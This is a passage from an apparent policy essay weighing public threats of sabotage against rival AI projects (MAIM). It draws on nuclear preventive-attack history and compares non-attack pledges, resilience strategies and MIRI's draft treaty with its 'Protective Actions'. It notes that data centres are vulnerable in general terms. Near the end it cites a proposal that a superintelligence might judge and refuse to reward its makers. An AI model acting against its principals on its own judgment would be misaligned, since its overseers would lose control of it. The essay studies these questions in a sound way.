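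Beijing seems to have feared an attack even without the speech. According to Chinese accounts, that September its leaders considered postponing the test until they had built replacement plants deeper inland. Mao decided to go ahead because he thought the bomb was mainly for frightening people and might as well start frightening them early. If that is right, fear of a preventive attack gave China a reason to hurry, as Mazarr expects MAIM to give rivals. But China had been facing American threats since the 1950s, and there is no sign that Alsop's columns influenced the decision.

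### The Soviet hints of 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union threatened China, at first in public. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in a border river. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), Mao wanted to deter the Soviets, but they concluded that China had become more aggressive. Later that month Moscow's Mandarin radio service reminded Chinese listeners that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles and China did not. Moscow then denied having threatened anyone. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, dismissed Soviet behaviour as "an empty show of strength", and Beijing left Moscow's proposals for border talks unanswered for weeks.

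China's leaders changed their minds in August. On 13 August, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers near the border with Kazakhstan. Five days later, over lunch in Washington, a Soviet diplomat (a KGB officer, according to the National Security Archive) asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials also asked foreign communist parties similar questions. On 27 August, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters about these questions but didn't mention the one asked in Washington.

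China began preparing for war at once. Its leaders set up a group to plan evacuating cities, told residents to dig shelters and ordered a mobilisation along the border. Zhou also met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September, and the two governments arranged to open formal negotiations on 20 October. Gerson considers this a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a country to negotiate.

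The threats also frightened Chinese leaders more than Moscow can have wanted. They suspected that Kosygin's aircraft would be full of commandos, and later that the negotiations were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Mao had left Beijing by mid-October, and on October 18 China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. A false alarm that week could have been catastrophic. No attack came, and Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, although it may have considered a conventional one more seriously. The negotiations produced no conclusive settlement for more than a decade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

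Public threats alone achieved very little in this case. Beijing dismissed the broadcasts and took the danger seriously only after more bloodshed and news of private approaches to other governments. We would expect this from Fearon's argument that threats are less convincing when they are easy to make.

One unofficial article did have an effect. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, wrote in the *London Evening News* that Soviet missiles were pointing at China's nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of any attack only afterwards. Gerson lists the article among the causes of further Chinese war preparations. By then the Chinese were already afraid, and they believed that Louis spoke for his government. In a crisis over AI, officials in Beijing might likewise believe that Schmidt speaks for the US government, given his past work for it.

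### Osirak, and the programme that came after it

Israel prepared its attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in secret. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* describes how Israeli leaders tried diplomatic pressure while their planners worked on the raid. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced only after the raid that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy that became known as the Begin Doctrine.

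Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council told Israel to refrain from any such attacks or threats and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour and withheld some fighter aircraft from Israel for a few weeks. The Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel never compensated Iraq.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor substantially delayed Saddam Hussein's pursuit of the bomb, although many people believed for years that it had kept him from getting one. One of his reasons is that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. A Belfer Center policy brief adds that Iraq had meant to use the reactor to gain know-how, in case it later acquired a more suitable one hidden from inspectors.

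Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite much waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024) calls the raid a self-fulfilling prophecy. That may be slightly overstated, because Saddam was at war with Iran and had a nuclear-armed enemy in Israel, so he might eventually have ordered a weapons programme without the raid.

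The attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor can't show what public threats do, because hardly anyone had threatened Iraq in public beforehand. It suggests instead that sabotage itself may lead a government to hide a project that outsiders could previously see. A government that lost a training run to hackers might likewise spend more on the project, continue it in secret and have fewer scruples about how it is run.

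When Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, almost no leaders condemned it. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some observers took this as a sign that other governments were secretly pleased. But Israel didn't admit to the attack for more than ten years, and Syria bulldozed the site and denied that it had been a reactor, so nobody was asking other governments to accept preventive attack as a principle. Horschig counts preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 in *Turning a Blind Eye* and finds that they have become more common, although few states openly admit to them.

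George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb the Syrian reactor. In his memoirs, quoted by Fuhrmann, he says that bombing a country with "no warning or announced justification" would have caused severe blowback. A justification that was already public and familiar might have made it easier to approve an attack, which is what critics of public advocacy fear.

### Two decades of threats against Iran

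The threats against Iran were far more public. American presidents repeatedly said that all options were on the table, and Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister for most of the period, said he would never let his people "live in the shadow of annihilation". In March 2015 John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, argued in the *New York Times* for bombing Iran and cited Osirak and the Syrian reactor as models. Three years later he became Donald Trump's national security adviser, but the United States had not bombed Iran by the time he left in 2019.

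Iran responded by building an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders revealed in 2009. It also negotiated, and in 2015 it accepted strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. A Washington Institute chapter had argued that the threat of preventive attack could spur diplomacy. The threat may have helped, but sanctions were also hurting Iran, and Iranians had elected a president who wanted a deal. After Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its programme far beyond the old limits.

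Iran had not yet decided to build a nuclear weapon in late 2024, according to Chatham House, but Israeli strikes that October had intensified a domestic debate about whether it needed one. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, scientists and military sites on 13 June 2025. Nine days later American bombers struck Fordow and two other sites. Iran then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and by July American forces were bombing the construction site of a nuclear power plant.

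Other governments reacted quite differently than they had in 1981. China, Russia and many Muslim countries condemned the June 2025 attacks, but the Security Council did not. The G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and Germany's chancellor said Israel was doing dirty work for everyone. In March 2026 the Council condemned only Iran's attacks.

Senaratne and Mahingoda argue in *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold* that the raids on Iraq and Syria helped to normalize such attacks, culminating in the attack on Iran in June 2025. The contrast with 1981 gives them some support, especially since close partners of the United States changed their position. But the cases differed. The United States was an attacker in 2025 and could have vetoed any resolution. Iraq's reactor was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards in 1981. Iran had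 enriched uranium to a level close to weapons grade and had fired missiles at Israel in 2024, and the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its obligations the day before the first attack. Some governments that tolerated the attack on Iran would surely have condemned one on a country with a better record.

If norms did weaken, the most likely causes are the earlier attacks and the statements of presidents and prime ministers. Bolton's article may have contributed slightly, but American bombers struck ten years after it appeared and almost six years after he left the White House.

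### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

These famous cases come from a longer list. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, beginning with Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. Many took place during wars that had started for other reasons. He also describes attacks that governments seriously considered and then dropped. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant and cancelled it at the last minute. (In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.)

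In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities but made a deal instead. In June 2006 William Perry, who had been defence secretary in 1994, and Ashton Carter, another former Pentagon official, urged the Bush administration in the *Washington Post* to destroy a North Korean missile on its launch pad. The administration declined. North Korea launched the missile two weeks later, and it failed in less than a minute.

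Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for patterns in every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including the attacks that never happened lets them study what makes a government consider attacking as well as what makes it act.

A history of violent conflict between two countries made such targeting much more likely (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). An estimate nearly three times its standard error would seldom arise by chance. Other researchers later reran the original code on the original data and got the same figures, which confirms the calculations but doesn't test whether the cases were well chosen.

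Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. States were willing to accept serious consequences if they thought a particular country's nuclear weapons would seriously threaten them.

That suggests the objection to public advocacy may focus on the wrong part of the advocates' message. Hendrycks and his co-authors make sabotage more respectable, and they also tell governments that a rival's superintelligence would destroy them. If condemnation rarely stops an attacker, making sabotage more respectable won't cause many more attacks. Persuading governments of that danger might, because the size of the threat seems to matter most.

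Condemnation does sometimes matter, though. Bush's refusal to bomb Syria is one example, and Fuhrmann reports that India held back from attacking Pakistan partly because its officials expected international condemnation. A statistical test on so few cases could easily miss an influence that decides only one or two of them.

### Whether MAIM resembles action against Iran

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear development. The Iran case is a good enough example of disrupting a project before it is finished.

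Iran, however, is a discouraging example of deterrence. Its leaders heard for about twenty years that a bid for nuclear weapons would end in an attack. They didn't give up enrichment, and they were attacked. A much larger war followed eight months after the first round of American bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the attacks slowed the programme. But they want MAIM to prevent conflict until states can agree on something more stable, and in Iran the conflict came before any such agreement.

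Iran's experience also makes Schelling's promise harder to believe. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the 2015 agreement, and the United States left it anyway. If Americans asked a Chinese official to accept data centre inspections in return for safety from sabotage, the official might well bring this up. The strikes then reduced what inspectors could see in Iran, whereas the more stable versions of MAIM require more visibility.

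The legal background also differs. Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it from building nuclear weapons, and the Security Council had ordered it in 2006 to stop enriching uranium. No treaty forbids a country from building superintelligence, so by invoking Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja gain some legitimacy from rules that have no counterpart for AI.

Iran was also much weaker than the United States. It could not bomb American nuclear facilities in return, although it did fire missiles at American bases and later hit data centres in the Gulf. China could do to American AI projects whatever the United States did to Chinese ones. That might make both countries more cautious than the United States was with Iran, as the advocates hope, or it might make an exchange of sabotage much harder to stop once it began. Iran's case can't show which is more likely, because only one side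 could destroy the other's programme.

### How much so few cases can prove

Most successful threats leave no record. If a government quietly dropped a nuclear programme in the 1970s because it feared an attack, historians may never find out, and the threat won't be counted as a success. Secret planning can also stay hidden. In 1988 McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, described the discussions about China as just talk, but documents released later showed serious planning. The known cases therefore overrepresent crises that became public, which were probably the ones that were going badly.

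There are also very few cases in which the target could have hit back with nuclear weapons. Of the five targets in the table, only the Soviet Union after 1949 and China in 1969 had them. Neither was attacked, but that offers little reassurance, because even if each had faced a 50 percent chance of attack, there would have been a 25 percent chance of both escaping.

The threats also came alongside other pressure, including border battles in 1969 and sanctions, assassinations and cyberattacks in Iran's case, so it is hard to tell how much of the response was to the words. The clearest evidence about words alone comes from writers who held no official position, and they also most resemble the advocates of MAIM. Russell, Alsop, Carter and Perry never got the attacks they thought might be necessary, and Bolton's came long after his article. These five are not a random sample, and people more readily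 forget advocates whose proposals went nowhere. Still, if essays by private citizens often led governments to launch preventive attacks within a few years, at least one of these should have done so.

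## What could be said instead, and with what effect

An author who thinks AI projects are dangerously easy to damage can say so without recommending that anyone damage them. Governments can also warn a rival in private, promise not to attack it, or threaten to enforce a limit that both sides have accepted. The table compares five kinds of statement, assuming the rival hears each one and takes it seriously.

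| Statement | What the rival learns | What reassurance it gets | Does it make attack easier to justify? | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public silence, with private warnings | Only what officials choose to tell it | Some, if the warning comes with a promise | No | A government that nobody warned races ahead, or a leak looks like a plot |
| A plain account of vulnerabilities | How exposed both sides are | None | Hardly | Saboteurs pick up useful details |
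| A threat tied to a named activity | What might provoke an attack | A little, since other projects should be safe | Yes | The rival cannot prove that it stayed below the line |
| A threat to enforce an agreed, verified limit | The limit and the penalty | More, since inspectors can clear it | Yes, mainly against violators | A government borrows the penalty and ignores the agreement |
| A pledge not to attack | That an attack would break a promise | The most, if it believes the pledge | No, it makes attack harder to justify | The rival relies on a promise that fails in a crisis |

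### Warnings and threats

Governments can speak plainly to each other while saying little in public. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, said that the United States had privately warned Russia against using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. He said publicly that the consequences would be "catastrophic", but the United States gave the details only to Russia. A president could warn Beijing about an intelligence recursion in the same way, without asking other governments to accept a general right to attack. Private hints can still frighten a rival badly, as Soviet approaches to foreign governments frightened China in 1969.

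Essayists have fewer private channels, though they can brief their own government, as Hendrycks did, or talk to Chinese experts at unofficial meetings. If they say nothing in public, a leading country may race without realising how its rivals would react.

Computer security has a useful custom for describing vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company first, gives it time to fix the problem (often 90 days) and then publishes. Nobody can replace a power line or a chip factory that quickly, so an author writing about them has to decide how much detail readers need. A minister needs to know that a large data centre can't run without cooling, but naming the make of the pumps would mostly help a saboteur.

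In Time, Hendrycks and Schmidt recommended a conditional threat. Anyone who defends such a threat has to argue that the attack would be justified, and the threat itself would probably violate the UN Charter. A clearer threat reassures a rival more, but Hendrycks and Khoja are content to start with an ambiguous one. A country that doesn't know what would trigger an attack can't know that it is complying. Ambiguity might make a reckless government more careful, but it might also make a frightened government more secretive.

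A threat would be more reassuring if the government making it accepted the same limit. In his newsletter, *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises a RAND paper that sets out seven possible American strategies. Under the one labelled deterrence, the United States halts its own frontier AI development above certain thresholds and stops foreign programmes from crossing those thresholds, destroying the programmes if necessary. Beijing would at least know that Washington wasn't attacking Chinese projects to win the race, although Beijing would have had no say in the thresholds. RAND mainly advises spending money now to keep several strategies available.

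### Mazarr's pledge not to attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes the opposite of MAIM, that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. (Strictly, most of the attacks he has in mind would be preventive rather than preemptive.) The United States could make the commitment official doctrine and be more open about its military posture. Mazarr doesn't expect promises to achieve much by themselves, because the two governments trust each other so little. He sees them as a starting point for other steps, such as cooperating to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. The United States could also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries don't expect it to subjugate them.

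The pledge belongs to a larger strategy that Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, which also has three practical parts:

- The United States would learn as much as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and improve its ability to trace attacks. Mazarr expects this intelligence to become more important than reporting on rival armed forces.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind, since a country that feels secure is less likely to do something desperate.
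- It would make itself harder to hurt. Besides protecting data centres, this means better cybersecurity, plans for running essential services during a disruption, training for the public and work on AI alignment. Mazarr considers this part the most important.

Mazarr would also have the United States keep the ability to retaliate. It would still threaten to punish an attack, which requires no right beyond ordinary self-defence.

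Some parts of his plan are in tension. American spies would need to get further into Chinese networks while their government promised not to damage anything there, and a Chinese engineer who found them might not believe the promise. American investment meant to calm officials in Washington could also alarm those in Beijing.

Mazarr's confidence comes from his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Even a very intelligent system would need time to get results, because people have to test discoveries and manufacture products. No single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He is more worried about a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm without instructions. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these.

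A simple game shows why the speed of the transition matters so much to a pledge. Root begins with a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow most if the countries cooperate, but each has a reason to sabotage the other whether or not it is sabotaged itself, so both do. Repeating the game can change the result.

Suppose two countries pledge not to sabotage each other. With invented numbers, each gets 3 points in a round when both keep the pledge and 1 when both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. After each round the game continues with probability *r*, and once either country breaks the pledge, both sabotage in every later round. Keeping the pledge is then worth 3/(1 − *r*) points on average and breaking it is worth 4 + *r*/(1 − *r*), so keeping it is better when *r* is above one third. If *r* is 0.9, a country expects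 30 points from keeping the pledge and 13 from breaking it, compared with about 3.3 and 4.1 if *r* is 0.1.

If Mazarr is right that progress is gradual, there will nearly always be another round, and the pledge can hold. But if an intelligence recursion could give one country a permanent lead, a government will at some point suspect that it is in the last round. The pledge would then be weakest in the crisis where the two countries had most wanted it to hold.

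India and Pakistan offer an encouraging precedent. Under their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, they have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992. They have fought since then, most recently in May 2025, but neither is known to have attacked a site on the lists. They had other reasons to hold back, including the risk of radioactive fallout and each other's nuclear weapons.

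A list also specifies what the Indian and Pakistani promise covers. Mazarr's pledge would protect "AI progress", but he doesn't say whether stealing a model's weights or cutting off a rival's chips would break it. Beijing would probably say that American chip controls already break it. But even a pledge limited to physical attacks would make such attacks harder to justify, because a president who ordered one would have to explain why it contradicted the government's own doctrine.

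### Surviving an attack or a rival's lead

A country can also make itself safer without relying on anyone's promises. In nuclear strategy, a country can "ride out" an attack if enough of its weapons survive to strike back. Missile submarines gave the superpowers that ability, so their leaders had less reason to fire at the first alarm. Frelinger and Mueller draw on that history for their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces change.

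Some writers think that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous, and that people favour one because they expect the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. These writers want the United States to avoid disaster however AGI arrives, and its leaders to have good options afterwards. They don't propose to win the race or to slow it down.

Resilience would presumably mean keeping copies of important models in several places, along with spare chips and backup power. A saboteur might still wreck a building, but the project would resume elsewhere. MAIM is meant to make a bid for superintelligence futile, and Rideout applies the same idea to attacks on AI. The United States could announce Rideout without claiming that anyone has a right to commit sabotage.

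Preparing to survive a rival's lead could also restrain the United States. In the earlier worked example, a country attacks when it expects to lose too much from its rival's dominance. If American forces could cope with a Chinese lead in AI, Washington would have less to lose by waiting, and so less reason to bomb Chinese data centres.

But Beijing learns little about American intentions from Rideout. A well-protected country may feel freer to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation. That worry helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their missile defences in 1972. Mazarr's pledge would address that worry, so the two proposals work better together than alone.

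### Broken promises and hardened data centres

MAIM's advocates don't believe promises of restraint will last. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break treaties that have no threat of force behind them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt to AI development unless someone can detect violations and stop them.

There is evidence for this scepticism. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

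The argument applies best to a promise to stop developing AI, because a country might break it in secret and profit enormously. Mazarr instead asks countries to promise not to attack one another's AI projects. If one of them bombed a data centre, everyone would know, and the victim could retaliate without a treaty. Covert sabotage is a harder problem because engineers may mistake it for a bug in a training run, so a government could go on breaking its pledge for years. The pledge would therefore protect data centres better against bombing than against hacking.

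Hardening is the other disagreement. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation.

A hardened project can still be open to inspection. The United States could put a data centre inside a mountain and let Chinese inspectors in. On Mazarr's view, this should be reassuring, because he doesn't think any one project could be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, want rivals to have leverage over each other's projects as well as being able to see them. China might be very alarmed if its inspectors saw a recursion begin at a site it couldn't damage.

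Much of what Mazarr means by resilience avoids this dispute. Backup generators for hospitals and better security for water companies don't protect a bid for dominance, and Beijing would find it hard to mistake them for one.

### Enforcing an agreement

A threat of force sets a different precedent when the target has accepted a rule, inspectors have found that it broke the rule, and other governments have approved the penalty. The attacker is then using a power that the agreement gives it, not claiming that any frightened government may act alone. According to the RAND paper that Clark summarises, enforcement is tied to trust, because if countries can't cooperate to restrain AI, restraint is possible only through more coercion.

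The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training an AI using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would also require owners to use a monitored facility for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

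Under the draft, a government that suspects another of a violation asks it to explain. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, can order an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

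Protective Actions include cyber sabotage and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. Other members agree not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression. These rules reassure a rival far more than an essay can, because the rival knows the limit in advance and inspectors can confirm that it has complied.

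However, the draft doesn't require the Council's approval before an attack. A single member with "credible evidence" may act, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that their deadlines are short enough for members to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it considers necessary for its security. Since the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own attack.

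*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar draft from If Anyone Builds It, has a 15-member council that decides by majority. The Security Council's five permanent members have seats but no veto. That would make the review more meaningful, although one country could still attack first.

Both drafts also allow attacks on countries that never joined and so never consented to the penalty, as members arguably did. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, a country that withdraws remains subject to Protective Actions, and members are to assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limits are so low that, by an estimate mentioned in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the permitted computing by 2025. A company outside the treaty could therefore become a target for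 training a chatbot that was fairly ordinary by that year. Against outsiders, the drafts come close to granting the unilateral right to attack that worries critics of MAIM, except that several governments would claim it together.

Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and say that it may require "pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. Their precedents include Stuxnet and the June 2025 airstrikes on Iran, which the Security Council had not authorised. A government could quote these passages to justify an attack and ignore the inspections the paper also proposes, much as India and North Korea used the parts of the Bush doctrine that suited them.

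The drafters considered leaving the threat unstated, as similar agreements often do. They chose to spell it out because they think the treaty depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone understands the consequences. Writing the threat down also let them set limits on its use, which is a good reason to be explicit, provided governments adopt the limits along with the threat. A stricter treaty could require the Council's approval before any use of force and permit force only against members. Enforcement would be slower, and non-members would face only sanctions and controls on chip sales, but the precedent would be much narrower.

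MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign such a treaty soon, and suggests that the US and China begin with milder statements. The two governments would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. That promise is closer to Mazarr's pledge than to MAIM. If it covered the power plants that supply data centres, it would rule out at least AI-assisted forms of the sabotage Hendrycks prefers.

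A treaty on superintelligence could also be backed by a penalty that gives nobody a reason to bomb a data centre. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a broad public agreement that anyone who breaks such a treaty should lose more than they gain. A future superintelligence would probably learn of the agreement from its training data, and if it shared human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it. But this would deter only a government that expected its AI to judge its makers, and Manheim accepts that a system might just obey the people running it. He thinks they would be foolish to build such a system, since they couldn't trust it.

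### One warning, written two ways

The following statement, composed for illustration, informs readers about a weakness:

> A large AI data centre is easy to find, needs constant power and cooling, and can take years to replace. Any capable government could disable one in the United States, China or anywhere else. Companies should keep copies of important models at other sites. Governments should agree on whom to call when a data centre fails, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack.

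A version that licenses an attack could begin in the same way:

> A large AI data centre is easy to find, needs constant power and cooling, and can take years to replace. Any capable government could disable one. If China uses its data centres to build superintelligence, the United States will be entitled to disable them, and it should start preparing now.

Both versions give a saboteur the same small amount of technical information. The licensing version adds a target, a trigger, a right and an instruction to prepare. An American official could use it to defend a strike in front of Congress, and a Chinese official could do the same after swapping the names of the two countries. The informing version would be of little use to either official in defending a strike, because it explains that an attack is possible but gives no reason to think it would be right.

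Replacing "will be entitled to" with "will probably try to" would turn the claim of a right into a forecast, though the instruction to prepare would still be advice. Wildeford and Delaney couldn't tell whether Hendrycks and his co-authors were claiming a right or making a forecast, and a careful choice of verb would have made that clear.

The informing version deters somewhat less. It describes what rivals could do to a data centre but not whether they would, so a government deciding whether to race learns less from it. The author could fix this by adding: "A government that fears a rival's superintelligence may attack these sites, and the attack could start a war." That would warn the leading government without telling its rivals that they have a right to attack.
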